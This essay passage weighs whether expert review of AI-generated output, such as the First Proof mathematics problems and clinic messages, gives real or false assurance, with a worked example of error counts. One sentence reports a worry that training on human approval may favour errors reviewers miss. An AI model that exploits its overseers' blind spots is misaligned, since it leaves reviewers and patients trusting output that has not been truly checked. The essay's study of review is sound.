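People who consider expert review necessary can point to cases where no other check was available. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that when the organisers tested AI systems on the problems, the systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI accepts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems "is hard to establish without expert review".

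The same episode shows how uncertain an expert verdict can be. On the advice of experts, OpenAI said that at least six of its own attempts were probably correct, but other mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six. Since other experts found the gaps, the episode is a reason to avoid treating the first favourable opinion as final, not a reason to avoid using experts.

Defenders of review can also cite Zhou and colleagues' study of dictated notes, in which 63.6% of notes contained a clinically significant error before people checked them and 7.8% did afterwards. Transcriptionists accounted for most of that reduction, so the study is good evidence for human checking in general but weaker evidence for review by the expert who signs the note.

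Critics who say that review gives false assurance can accept all of this, because their concern is what organisations and the public do once they believe an expert has checked the text. A patient who thinks her doctor has read a message closely has less reason to question it. Managers may drop the lookups and comparisons that would have caught errors the expert cannot see. When an error gets through, the blame falls on a reviewer who may have had no practical way to find it. Some researchers also worry that training models on human approval may favour the errors that reviewers miss.

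Review can even increase the number of errors that reach readers if it encourages people to use more AI-generated content. Suppose a cautious clinic would send only 1,000 unreviewed AI drafts a year, of which 50 contain an error. With a physician approving them, the clinic feels safe sending 5,000. Her detection rate stays at 60%, so she catches 150 of the 250 errors and 100 reach patients, twice as many as before. The clinic may still be right to expand if the other 4,900 messages help people who would otherwise have waited days for a reply, but it should decide knowing that about one message in 50 will contain an error.

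Whether the defenders or the critics are right about an organisation therefore depends a good deal on what it would do without the reviewer. Even a 40% detection rate is a benefit if the organisation would otherwise send the same drafts unread. But relying on an expert's approval may make its output less safe if it would otherwise send fewer drafts or check them against the record.
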